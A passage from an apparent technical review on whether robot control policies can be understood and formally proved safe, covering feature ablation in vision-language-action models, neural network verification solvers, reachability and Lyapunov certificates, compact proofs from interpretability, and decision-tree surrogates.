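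The results for speed followed the same pattern, with steering having an effect for "slow" but not for "fast". Here the researchers calculated the steered actions but let the robot execute only the unsteered ones. They therefore showed that steering made the policy issue slower commands along an ordinary path, but not that a robot executing those commands would complete the task more slowly. Even if it did, a lower average speed wouldn't guarantee that the robot stayed below a safe maximum, so an engineer who wants to protect a person nearby would do better to cap the speed in the motor controller.

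### Removing one feature at a time

Words are an indirect way to find the neurons that matter for movement. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) started from the movement itself. They picked out the points in each rollout needed to trace the gripper's path and grouped them into recurring events such as approaching, grasping and releasing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the policy's activations and ranked the features by how sharply their activity changed at these events. For comparison, they ranked features by average activity over the whole task and drew a random sample from the remaining features. They removed the selected features one at a time and ran the policy in simulation.

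| Where the feature was removed | No removal | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π₀.₅ backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π₀.₅ expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π₀.₅ expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The figures are average success rates over three to five features. In OpenVLA, removing the event features lowered success much more than removing the most active ones, so the timing of a feature's activity is informative in that model. In π₀.₅'s expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing its tasks. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as a sign that the features are specific to particular events. Removing a feature also changes the activations in proportion to how active it was,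 so removing a very active feature causes a larger disturbance than removing a typical random one. When they removed event features on tasks other than those the features were selected for, success dropped by nearly the same amount.

Scaling a feature up gave more specific results. On two simulated tasks in which π₀.₅ had to place a bowl, amplifying a single feature by half made the robot lift the bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher, and it succeeded in all 50 trials. Both features gave useful control, but the ranking of events had identified only one of them. The other came from the random sample.

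### Accurate reconstructions that break the policy

To test whether sparse autoencoder features capture what a policy uses, researchers usually measure how much of the variance in its activations the autoencoder reconstructs. A stricter test is to replace the activations with their reconstructions and see whether the robot can still do its job.

Grant and colleagues trained an autoencoder on π₀.₅'s activations, averaged over the 50 actions that the model's action expert prepares at once. It reconstructed more than 95 per cent of the variance, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, success in simulation fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. An autoencoder that processed the 50 positions separately kept success at 81.3 per cent.

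Such a gap can arise even when averaging preserves most of the variance. Suppose 96 per cent of the variance comes from things that all 50 positions have in common, such as the identity of the task. Averaging over the positions preserves this part and discards the other 4 per cent, which contains everything that distinguishes the first action from the fiftieth. The average still encodes the task accurately, but not when to close the gripper. In SmolVLA, where the positions differ less, averaging did almost no harm.

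Averaging isn't the only cause. Jin and colleagues processed every position separately, and their autoencoder reconstructed 99.9 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of OpenVLA. But when the reconstruction replaced the layer's original activations, OpenVLA's success rate was zero. OpenVLA chooses each action value from 256 levels, so a tiny error can shift a value to the next level, and the errors build up. The robot typically stopped moving, and because the camera images then no longer changed, it stayed stuck. π₀.₅, which outputs continuous numbers, kept a success rate of at least 95 per cent in the same test.

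The removal experiments avoided this damage by adding only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

Here h is the original activation, z and z′ are the features before and after the edit, and D turns features back into activations. The edit preserves whatever part of h the autoencoder fails to capture, and that part can still affect the policy's actions. This is sensible in an experiment, but it means the policy's good behaviour may depend on things the features don't describe. In OpenVLA's last layer, the features miss only 0.5 per cent of the variance, yet leaving out this remainder cuts the success rate from 68 to 35 per cent. A safety argument based on the features would have to account for this remainder.

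### The missing steps, and what rewards might change

These experiments have identified causes of the robot's behavior, since editing the backbone can select a task and editing the expert can stop a movement or change its height. The experiments do not cover the steps in between, where π₀.₅ computes from the camera images where an object is and how to reach it. A claim that an arm will keep its distance from a person depends on those steps.

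Redundancy makes these steps hard to trace. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the cases they tested, depending on the policy. As in smaller networks, this may only mean that other features did the same job. Researchers can also locate important parts of a policy without explaining them. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, chose 20 attention heads, the components that move information between positions, by how well their activations predicted demonstrated actions. Fine-tuning these heads and the associated feed-forward layers on 20 demonstrations gave π₀ a 90 per cent success rate at picking up a cube, compared with 75 per cent for a standard method that adjusts many more weights, but it didn't show what the heads compute.

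Developers have also tuned VLAs with reinforcement learning, as in RIPT-VLA and SimpleVLA-RL. Grant and colleagues mention both without examining them, and none of the other studies in this section covers a reward-tuned VLA. The same tools should work on reward-tuned VLAs, but the findings may not hold for them. Rewards can make a policy follow objects more reliably if the objects move around during training and only the right one earns a reward. They can also strengthen a preference for the wrong object, as Robometer's scores did in the drawer task.

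Injecting recordings into the last layers would not distinguish these outcomes, because a recording replays much the same way however the policy was trained. The edit that selects a goal in the backbone is more promising. Engineers could tune a VLA on Robometer's scores and apply the edit for "open the middle drawer" before and after tuning. If the arm reached for the middle drawer before tuning and the upper one afterwards, even though the edit still produced the same activations as the real instruction, they would know to look for the fault in the later steps that turn a goal into movement.

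## Can a controller be proved safe without understanding it?

Researchers can explain only parts of what robot policies compute, but a safety property has to hold in every case. Formal verification tries to prove safety without such an explanation. A solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, works directly on the network's weights and a written safety property, so nobody has to know what the neurons represent.

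### Checking one decision

The most mature methods check a single decision. Engineers choose a set X of inputs, such as every sensor reading within some noise bound of a typical one, and a set Y of unsafe outputs, then try to prove that no input in X produces an output in Y. The exact set of possible outputs is usually too hard to compute, so many solvers compute an over-approximation, which is a larger set guaranteed to contain it. If this larger set doesn't overlap Y, the solver has certified that the network is safe for every input in X. If it does, the network may still be safe, because it may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

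Consider a network with one input x and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₂ − h₁

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Let x be a proximity reading between 0 and 1, and let y be the speed, in metres per second, at which the policy commands an arm to back away from a person. A negative y moves the arm towards the person, and the engineers count any y below −0.2 as unsafe.

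The simplest over-approximation tracks the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. These bounds allow their difference y to be anything from −1 to 1. This interval includes unsafe values, so it doesn't show whether the controller is safe.

The bound is so loose because the interval method treats each appearance of a variable in a calculation as a separate variable. It therefore allows y = −1, which would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and so x would have to be 1 and 0 at once. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem.

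A solver can do better by splitting the inputs at x = 0.5, where h₁ becomes active, and keeping the formulas instead of only their ranges:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, h₁ = 2x − 1 and h₂ = x, so y = 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 0.5.

The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the policy never moves the arm towards the person. With plain intervals, the second half would still give a range from −0.5 to 1, and the solver would have to split it twice more to complete the proof.

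### How solvers search

Exact solvers turn the network and the unsafe condition into a system of constraints, then search for an input that satisfies all of them. Any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the safety property. Other solvers start with a geometric shape that contains all the inputs, compute how each layer transforms it, and check whether the final shape overlaps the unsafe outputs.

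A third approach, linear bound propagation, encloses each neuron's output between two straight-line functions of the input. In the example, h₁ never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so h₁ ≤ x. Since h₂ = x, this gives y ≥ 0, which proves safety without any splitting. When the linear bounds are too loose, the solver splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a strategy called branch and bound.

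The solver α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, came first in the 2025 edition of an annual neural network verification contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). NeuralSAT, which adds techniques from logical constraint solving, came second. Solvers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, because a solver that sometimes "proves" false statements is worse than having no solver. The organisers often didn't know the right answer, so when two solvers disagreed, they accepted a claimed violation only if the solver supplied a counterexample that they could run through the network. Marzari and colleagues found that bound propagation also outperformed exact solvers on reinforcement-learning policies as the number of properties to check grew.

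If 50 neurons can each be active or inactive somewhere in X, a solver has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations to check, or about 10¹⁵. Good solvers rule out most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample doesn't show engineers how much of X is unsafe. Some methods therefore try to find every input that leads to an unsafe output. This is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which is generally harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with faster ones, on small networks that they describe as reinforcement-learning policies:

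| Task | Method | Unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (rejoining another aircraft) | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
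| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) introduced RF-ProVe, which learns the shape of the region from random samples and gives a high-confidence guarantee instead of a proof. On VCAS it was about 21,000 times faster than the exact method. Most of that gain came from not having to cover the whole region, since PREMAP, which made no errors in this comparison, was already about 500 times faster at nearly the same coverage. An earlier probabilistic method, ε-ProVe, returns boxes of inputs that are almost entirely safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) used an exact counter to check all 252 boxes for one network, and the guarantee held.

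Engineers can use these maps to decide where to collect more training data or which states the robot should avoid. The maps are less useful for judging whether the controller is safe, because with 90.5 per cent coverage they miss almost a tenth of the unsafe region. An input outside the mapped region may therefore still be unsafe.

### Following the closed loop

Even a complete proof about single decisions doesn't rule out a collision, because an arm that always backs away may do so too slowly. To cover the closed loop, the solver also needs a model of how each state leads to the next. Reachability analysis starts from the set of allowed starting states. It computes a set containing every action the policy could choose in those states, then a set containing every state those actions could lead to, and repeats this for each time step. If none of these sets of states includes an unsafe one,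 the modelled robot can't reach an unsafe state within those time steps.

Errors in an interval calculation can build up quickly. Suppose a joint is x units from its target, and at each step the controller moves it by u = −0.5x. The distance halves each time, so a joint that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of its target after ten steps. An interval calculation ignores the link between x and u. It puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore the next position, x + u, between −1.5 and 1.5. This range grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it stretches from about −58 to 58.

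Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, limit this growth by enclosing a network's output as a linear function of the state plus a small error interval. This keeps the link between output and state, so in the example they would obtain x + u = 0.5x. For six simulated quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total, they computed enclosures for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. For a simulated planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the enclosure of the hand's position was still 44 to 53 per cent wider than the sampled spread, even after they had split the starting set into 512 parts. Samples can miss extreme cases, so the true widths lie between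 those of the samples and those of the enclosures.

### Certificates that cover all future time

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function V can cover all future time with a single condition. It assigns a number to each state, 0 at the target state x* and more than 0 everywhere else, a bit like the height of a ball in a bowl. If x moves at velocity f(x) under the controller, the condition is:

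∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x in the region except x*

The gradient ∇V(x) points in the direction in which V increases fastest, so the left side is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. V falls wherever this rate is negative. If the condition holds throughout a region V(x) ≤ c, a robot that starts there can't leave and eventually approaches the target. For the joint that halves its distance at each step, the equivalent condition is that V falls at each step. With V = x², it falls from x² to 0.25x², and this one-line proof covers every starting position and all future time.

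A Lyapunov function can also prove a safety property if the region V(x) ≤ c contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe states. A barrier certificate proves safety more directly and doesn't require the robot to settle at a target. It is a function that is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and wherever it equals zero, it must decrease as the robot moves. The robot therefore can't become unsafe, because the function would have to rise through zero first.

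For complex robots, nobody can write such functions by hand, so researchers train a second network to serve as V or as the barrier. They must then prove that the condition holds throughout the region, which is a hard verification problem. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses this problem for barriers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained a controller together with its Lyapunov function. They searched for states that violated the condition, trained on those, and then used α,β-CROWN to prove that the condition held. The proof took four seconds for an oscillator with two state variables, compared with almost 11 hours using an older solver. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, the proof took 21 hours.

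### The largest certified systems

Li and colleagues proved less about systems with more variables. They proved that a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, which has six variables, stays within a certain region, but not that it reaches its target. That proof took 58 hours. For a full quadrotor, which has 12 variables, they had no proof. They simulated more than a million flights from within the region, and all of them reached the target, but longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Such a state means that this particular V can't prove that the quadrotor won't crash, though the quadrotor may still be safe.

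Harapanahalli and colleagues produced one of the larger recent proofs for a neural controller, for a quadrotor with ten state variables. They proved a property called contraction, which means that any two nearby paths x and x′ approach each other:

d(x(t), x′(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) × d(x(0), x′(0))

Here d is the distance between the two paths, using a measure that the researchers also learned, and c > 0 is the rate at which the paths approach each other. Two improvements made the proof feasible. A mathematical shortcut reduced the number of extreme cases from over 10³⁰ to 1,024. The researchers also rearranged the formula they had to bound, which made the interval bounds tighter. In a one-variable example, this lowered the upper bound from 1.5 to 0, the highest value that would still allow a proof. The result is useful for following a planned path, but it holds only while both paths stay in the region,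 and it does not show that the robot will avoid obstacles.

| System | State variables | What the researchers established |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Proof that every start in a region leads to a small area around balance |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Proof that it stays in a region |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Proof that nearby paths converge while they stay in a region |
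| Quadrotor (Li and colleagues) | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated flights reached the target |
| Arm with ten joints (Shen and Chou) | 40 | Enclosure of one second of motion |
| Six linked quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | 72 | Enclosure of two seconds of motion |

The last two rows show how far reachability calculations can scale, but an enclosure does not by itself prove that a trained controller avoids an unsafe set. In the first three rows, the researchers trained the controllers to satisfy the certificate rather than to maximise a task reward, which probably makes proofs much easier. Shen and Chou found that networks trained without a penalty on enclosure size had much looser enclosures. A policy trained only on a machine-generated reward could therefore be safe and still be very hard to verify.

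In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a four-legged robot to do a handstand on a moving platform, with a penalty whenever it violated a contraction condition in a sampled state. They call the method certified, but their theorem extends the condition from the samples to a whole region only if certain bounds on the robot's physics and the networks hold. The paper assumes these bounds, and that the robot never leaves the region, without reporting values to show that the theorem applies to this robot. The test results are impressive but inconsistent, because a table lists no failures in 2,500 simulated episodes while the text gives an average failure rate of 10 per cent. The real robot kept its handstand in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second. These tests are evidence that the training method works, but they are not a formal proof.

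### Why the proofs don't reach large robot policies

Every closed-loop proof depends on its model of the surroundings. Shen and Chou state that their planner's guarantees apply to the dynamics their network has learned, which may differ from the real ones. Engineers can widen the enclosures to allow for a bounded error, but they need evidence that the real error stays within the bound. If they estimate the bound from measurements, the guarantee for the real robot becomes partly statistical.

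Controllers with many state variables are also harder to verify. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the check with tighter bounds and graphics processors, but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of variables and can eventually become intractable. Large policies are hard to verify too, and VLAs such as π₀.₅ have billions of weights. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes reachability analysis as feasible for controllers with hundreds of neurons but not for motion planners with millions. It therefore leaves the planner unverified and uses a small, verified controller to track the planned motion.

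Camera images make it hard even to write down X. Engineers can easily describe every image whose pixels differ only slightly from a given one, but that set covers little more than sensor noise. If a hand moves 5 centimetres, many pixels change a lot, and a range of pixel values wide enough to include the new image would also include countless images that no camera could produce. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead describes how images change geometrically.

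A policy with memory raises a similar problem, because its action also depends on a hidden state built up from earlier observations. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard over-approximations include hidden states that no real history could produce, so a solver may report a violation that can never happen. Most VLAs are based on transformers, which add calculations that don't consist of straight-line pieces and can take in histories of varying length. Some solvers accept transformers, but Marzari and colleagues conclude that existing methods scale poorly to them.

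Long runs also remain difficult to verify. When Shen and Chou analyzed a quadrotor's neural controller over runs up to five times as long as in their main tests, some of the enclosures became infinitely large. Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid this growth, but only if someone can find a suitable function and prove that it works.

### Does a proof make interpretability unnecessary?

If solvers overcame all these limits, it seems engineers could do without interpretability. Of the two arms that slowed down near people in every test, one did so because the testers wore orange vests. If X includes people without vests, a solver would find a counterexample for that arm, and nobody would have to work out which neurons respond to orange. It also wouldn't matter that a language model wrote the reward or that a reward model favoured the wrong drawer. The solver uses only the finished weights, so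 a faulty reward can make the policy unsafe but can't invalidate the proof.

This argument is correct as far as it goes, but someone still has to write the right property. Manganaris and colleagues note that the requirement that a system behave "as desired" is full of ambiguity, which engineers can begin to remove only by choosing a formal model of the system. Small slips can then change the meaning completely. In temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ⇒ means "implies", the rule that a robot must never be in a conference room while people are using it is:

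□(busy ⇒ not inside)

Without the brackets, the formula usually means that if the room is always busy, the robot is not inside at the start. A robot could satisfy this and still interrupt every meeting, as long as the room is empty at some point. People can also misread a specification that someone else has written correctly.

A clearly written rule can still be wrong. In the drawer task, a ban on moving unnamed objects by more than a millimetre would have ruled out nearly all of the initial policy's successes, because the robot also nudged another drawer. A limit of 20 millimetres would allow small nudges, but also let the robot push a glass off the edge of a table. Engineers have to know what could go wrong to choose a sensible limit for each object, and the solver can't supply that knowledge.

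The set of inputs needs the same care. If the engineers described people only as they appeared in the tests, everyone in X would be wearing an orange vest. The solver could then produce a valid proof for an arm that ignores anyone without a vest. Someone who had looked inside the policy and found that it relied on the colour orange would know to add people without vests to X.

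## Can understanding a controller make a safety proof possible?

Knowing how a policy works helps engineers choose the right safety property, and it might also shorten the proof. In the two-neuron example, noticing that one neuron never exceeds the other was enough to prove safety at once, whereas plain intervals needed several splits. Researchers have tried to gain the same advantage for whole networks, either by turning an explanation of a network into a proof about it or by replacing the network with a policy simple enough to read and verify.

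### From explanation to proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on the toy problem of finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers from different random starting weights. Each has about 8,300 weights, and on average they get 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs right.

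The researchers studied one of these networks closely and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The network gives each of the four numbers a weight, called attention, that grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so 45 gets about 480 times as much attention as 40. The network then copies whatever it attended to. Even in a close case such as 44, 44, 44, 45, the largest number gets just over half of the attention.

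They used this explanation to write programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can never be below the calculated figure. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program needs. They compared 102 such strategies, including these:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
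| Nothing about the network (runs every input) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths and how attention depends on the numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with attention reduced to a single pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on what the pattern leaves out | 4 million | 28.4% |

The proof in the second row is about 4 million times shorter than running all 16.8 million inputs, and its guarantee is less than 5 points lower. It works because the researchers could show that the network is right on a mixed input if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and guarantee less, because the explanation describes the network imperfectly. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to assume the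 worst possible values, which is much harsher than an ordinary ablation.

This harshness makes the method a good test of explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention closely followed the single pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case where such a test is badly needed. Two research groups published convincing but contradictory explanations of the same kind of network, one that learns group operations. A 2025 follow-up study applied compact proofs to these networks and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

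A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy is still far from a safety property. It leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unverified, and if the network controlled a robot, any of them could make it hit someone. In this toy problem, the researchers could check each remaining input by running the network on it. A robot's continuous measurements allow infinitely many inputs, so engineers would have to pass the remaining regions to a solver. The explanation would still have helped if it reduced the solver's work to a small part of the input set.

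### Why small errors become large ones

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The network computes its attention by multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a single simple pattern. Simplifying each matrix separately left small remainders with no recognisable structure. These remainders hardly matter in the real network, but the proof had to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers could avoid this by multiplying out the full matrices, but then the proof would no longer be short.

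More layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the error limit ε grows from one layer to the next:

εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here δₗ is the new error that the explanation makes at layer l, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify an error it receives. Suppose every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives. The limit on the total error is then 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and about 10 after ten. For a network with 18 layers, like the action expert in π₀.₅, the limit would be about 2,600, even if the actual errors mostly cancelled out.

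Researchers had to write each proof by hand for each network and task. The same paper shows how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared set of features. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, this method gave a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training made it possible to keep only the strongest feature at each neuron and still retain about 60 per cent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

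Nobody seems to have published a compact proof about a control policy, although the search for one was limited. A small policy like the HalfCheetah one would be a reasonable place to start. It has only two hidden layers, so errors have little room to grow inside the network, though they could still build up in the closed loop. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst ones may help, but this would weaken a safety proof, because engineers most need it to cover the worst errors.

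### Imitating the network with a decision tree

Engineers can avoid the network's complexity by training a simpler policy, called a surrogate, to imitate the network and then verifying the surrogate. VIPER, a well-known method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, turns a neural policy into a decision tree.

Copying the network's recorded decisions doesn't work well, because the tree makes small mistakes and drifts into states that the recordings don't cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system, asks the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached, adds these answers to the training data and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times. It also concentrates on the states where a wrong decision is costly, by giving each state s the weight

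max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the network expects after action a. For a robot in the middle of an empty hall, all directions are about equally good and the weight is small. At the top of a staircase it is large.

VIPER's inventors proved that a tree they had extracted would balance a pole on a cart for the first 10 steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) produced its own VIPER trees for this task and checked three with almost perfect scores. It confirmed the result for 10 steps but could not prove any of the three safe for 200. One tree let the pole fall or the cart leave its track from 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a failure. The reward gives one point for every step without a violation, so it covers the safety rule completely, but a high average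 score still didn't show that the tree was safe.

### From the tree back to the network

If the network is what runs on the robot, a proof about the tree isn't enough. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show how wide this gap can be. They trained simulated drones by reinforcement learning to capture three targets on a grid of 20 × 20 squares while exchanging messages. The designers set the rewards by hand, with 10 points for each target and a deduction of 1 for each collision. For a team of five drones, the researchers then fitted decision trees that chose the same action as the network 97.9 per cent of the time. From the trees they built a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a system with random elements. They also ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated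 episodes:

| Event within 200 steps | Trees, calculated by PRISM | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The figures for safety are close. But this agreement comes from the simulations, and the proof doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 99 per cent of steps and the disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree throughout a 200-step rollout is then

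0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

In the other 87 per cent of rollouts, the network at some point takes an action the tree would not have taken, and the proof does not cover what follows. With 97.9 per cent agreement, the network and the tree would match throughout in only about 1.4 per cent of rollouts.

Real disagreements may cluster in a few rollouts, so these figures are only a guide. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that doesn't depend on independence. If the tree fails with probability p, the rollout has H steps and the two policies disagree on a fraction ε of them, the network fails with a probability of at most

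p + H × ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. To prove that collisions stay below their limit of 1 per cent, the tree would have to match the network on about 99.9965 per cent of steps. When they allowed 20 questions in a row instead of 15, each tree grew from about 1,800 questions to 4,200, but agreement rose only to 98.3 per cent, which is still far too low.

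Most disagreements are harmless. Only 7 per cent of them occurred when a drone was within two squares of another, which probably explains why the collision figures match so well. But the researchers know this from observing rollouts, so the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the 10,000 simulated episodes, which would have been enough by themselves to show that collisions are rarer than 1 per cent. The calculation for the trees isn't fully rigorous either, because it estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded flights. The trees are still useful for inspection because an engineer can trace the short series of questions that leads to a risky move.

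*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for its extracted controllers. The researchers generated its proofs with GPT-6 Astra and then checked them. The proofs establish that an extracted controller is exactly right, but extending this result to the trained network requires further assumptions that no finite number of experiments can establish.

### Closing the gap

A proof about a surrogate would carry over to the network if engineers could limit the disagreement for every input instead of measuring it on a sample. Take the joint from the previous section, which halves its distance x from the target at each step. Suppose this rule is a surrogate for a neural controller, and a solver has proved that the network's command never differs from the rule's by more than 0.02 for any x between −1 and 1. For the network, the next distance is then at most

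0.5 × |x| + 0.02

A joint that starts between −1 and 1 therefore always stays in that range and eventually settles within about 0.04 of the target. This is a proof about the original network over all future time, but most of the reasoning is about the simple rule. The solver only had to compare single decisions, which is the kind of problem it handles best. It still had to examine the network itself, so the usual limits on size and camera images apply. The approach also needs a surrogate that is close to the network everywhere, including in rare states that contributed little to its training.

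If a decision tree chooses between "left" and "right", its error relative to the network can't be a small number like 0.02. Engineers could instead use the solver to find all the regions where the tree and network may disagree, then prove that both actions are safe there.

If a system has few enough states to list, a surrogate is unnecessary. Tools such as COOL-MC query the network for its action in every state it can reach and build the model from those actions. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends such a tool to study what happens inside the network in the states that satisfy a safety property, so the proof comes first and helps with the explanation.

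### Running the readable policy itself

The simplest way to close the gap is to put the surrogate on the robot and use the network only as its teacher. Whether this is practical depends on how well the surrogate performs. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, tried it in simulation with a four-legged Unitree A1. They trained a neural policy for each of four gaits by reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards, using about 205 hours of simulated experience. They then fitted three kinds of simpler policy to 10 minutes of data per gait:

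| Type of policy | Variation in the network's actions it reproduces | Result when it runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of many small decision trees | 95–99% | Stable, 2 to over 10% more reward than the network |
| Sum of lookup tables, for one or two observations each | 96–99% | Stable, about as good |
| Short mathematical formulas | 66–73% | Falls apart after a couple of strides |

The first two types outperformed their teacher in most cases, so imitation doesn't have to reduce performance. The formulas were the easiest to read but useless on their own. When the network took over at every second step, however, they matched or beat the other two types, and in some gaits earned 10 to 12 per cent more reward. Frequent corrections evidently compensated for their mistakes, so a surrogate that does well with such corrections may still be unfit to run without them.

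Acero and Li could also see that, for most joints, the observation that mattered was the previous command to the same or a neighbouring joint. This makes sense because smooth walking changes little from one fiftieth of a second to the next, but the finding hardly explains how the robot avoids falling. They did not try to prove any of the policies safe.

König and colleagues did try to prove the safety of trees that control the system themselves. They trained the trees directly by reinforcement learning instead of having them imitate a network. A tree suits reachability analysis because it divides the states into boxes and takes the same action throughout each box. The solver can therefore split the set of possible states along the box boundaries and apply one action to each piece. If the solver can't prove safety, it traces the problem back to earlier states, and they then train the tree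 from those states.

On the task of balancing a pole, this raised the average number of steps that could be proved safe from 64 to at least 93 out of 200. In most runs the solver then ran out of memory, although the system has only four state variables. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a task with two state variables, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the procedure produced a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs and the score rose. That proof shows that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position, but not that it avoids harm. Without training on the problem states, the same procedure succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so this training helped modestly.

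### Controllers that a language model writes

A language model can also write the policy itself as code, instead of writing a reward for training one. In *HuGo*, Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write such a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The code reads the positions of the robot and the objects, and sets many times a second where the robot should walk, where its hands should go and how high it should hold its body. A fixed neural policy turns these commands into joint movements. After each round of simulated attempts, GPT-5.4 reviews the measurements and some video frames and edits the code.

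With one of the two neural policies tested, the best of ten programs succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of attempts on five simulated tasks, such as pressing a button or lifting a box. A neural policy trained on hand-designed rewards to give the same commands succeeded in at most 11 per cent. On the physical robot, the best program for the button succeeded in 14 of 15 trials. Another program's success rate fell from 90 per cent in simulation to 20 per cent on the robot. GPT-5.4 found from the recordings that the hand was stopping a few centimetres short and added a margin to the target. After further edits, the rate returned to 90 per cent. An engineer can read such a correction in the code and judge whether it is sensible, which isn't possible with a change to thousands of weights.

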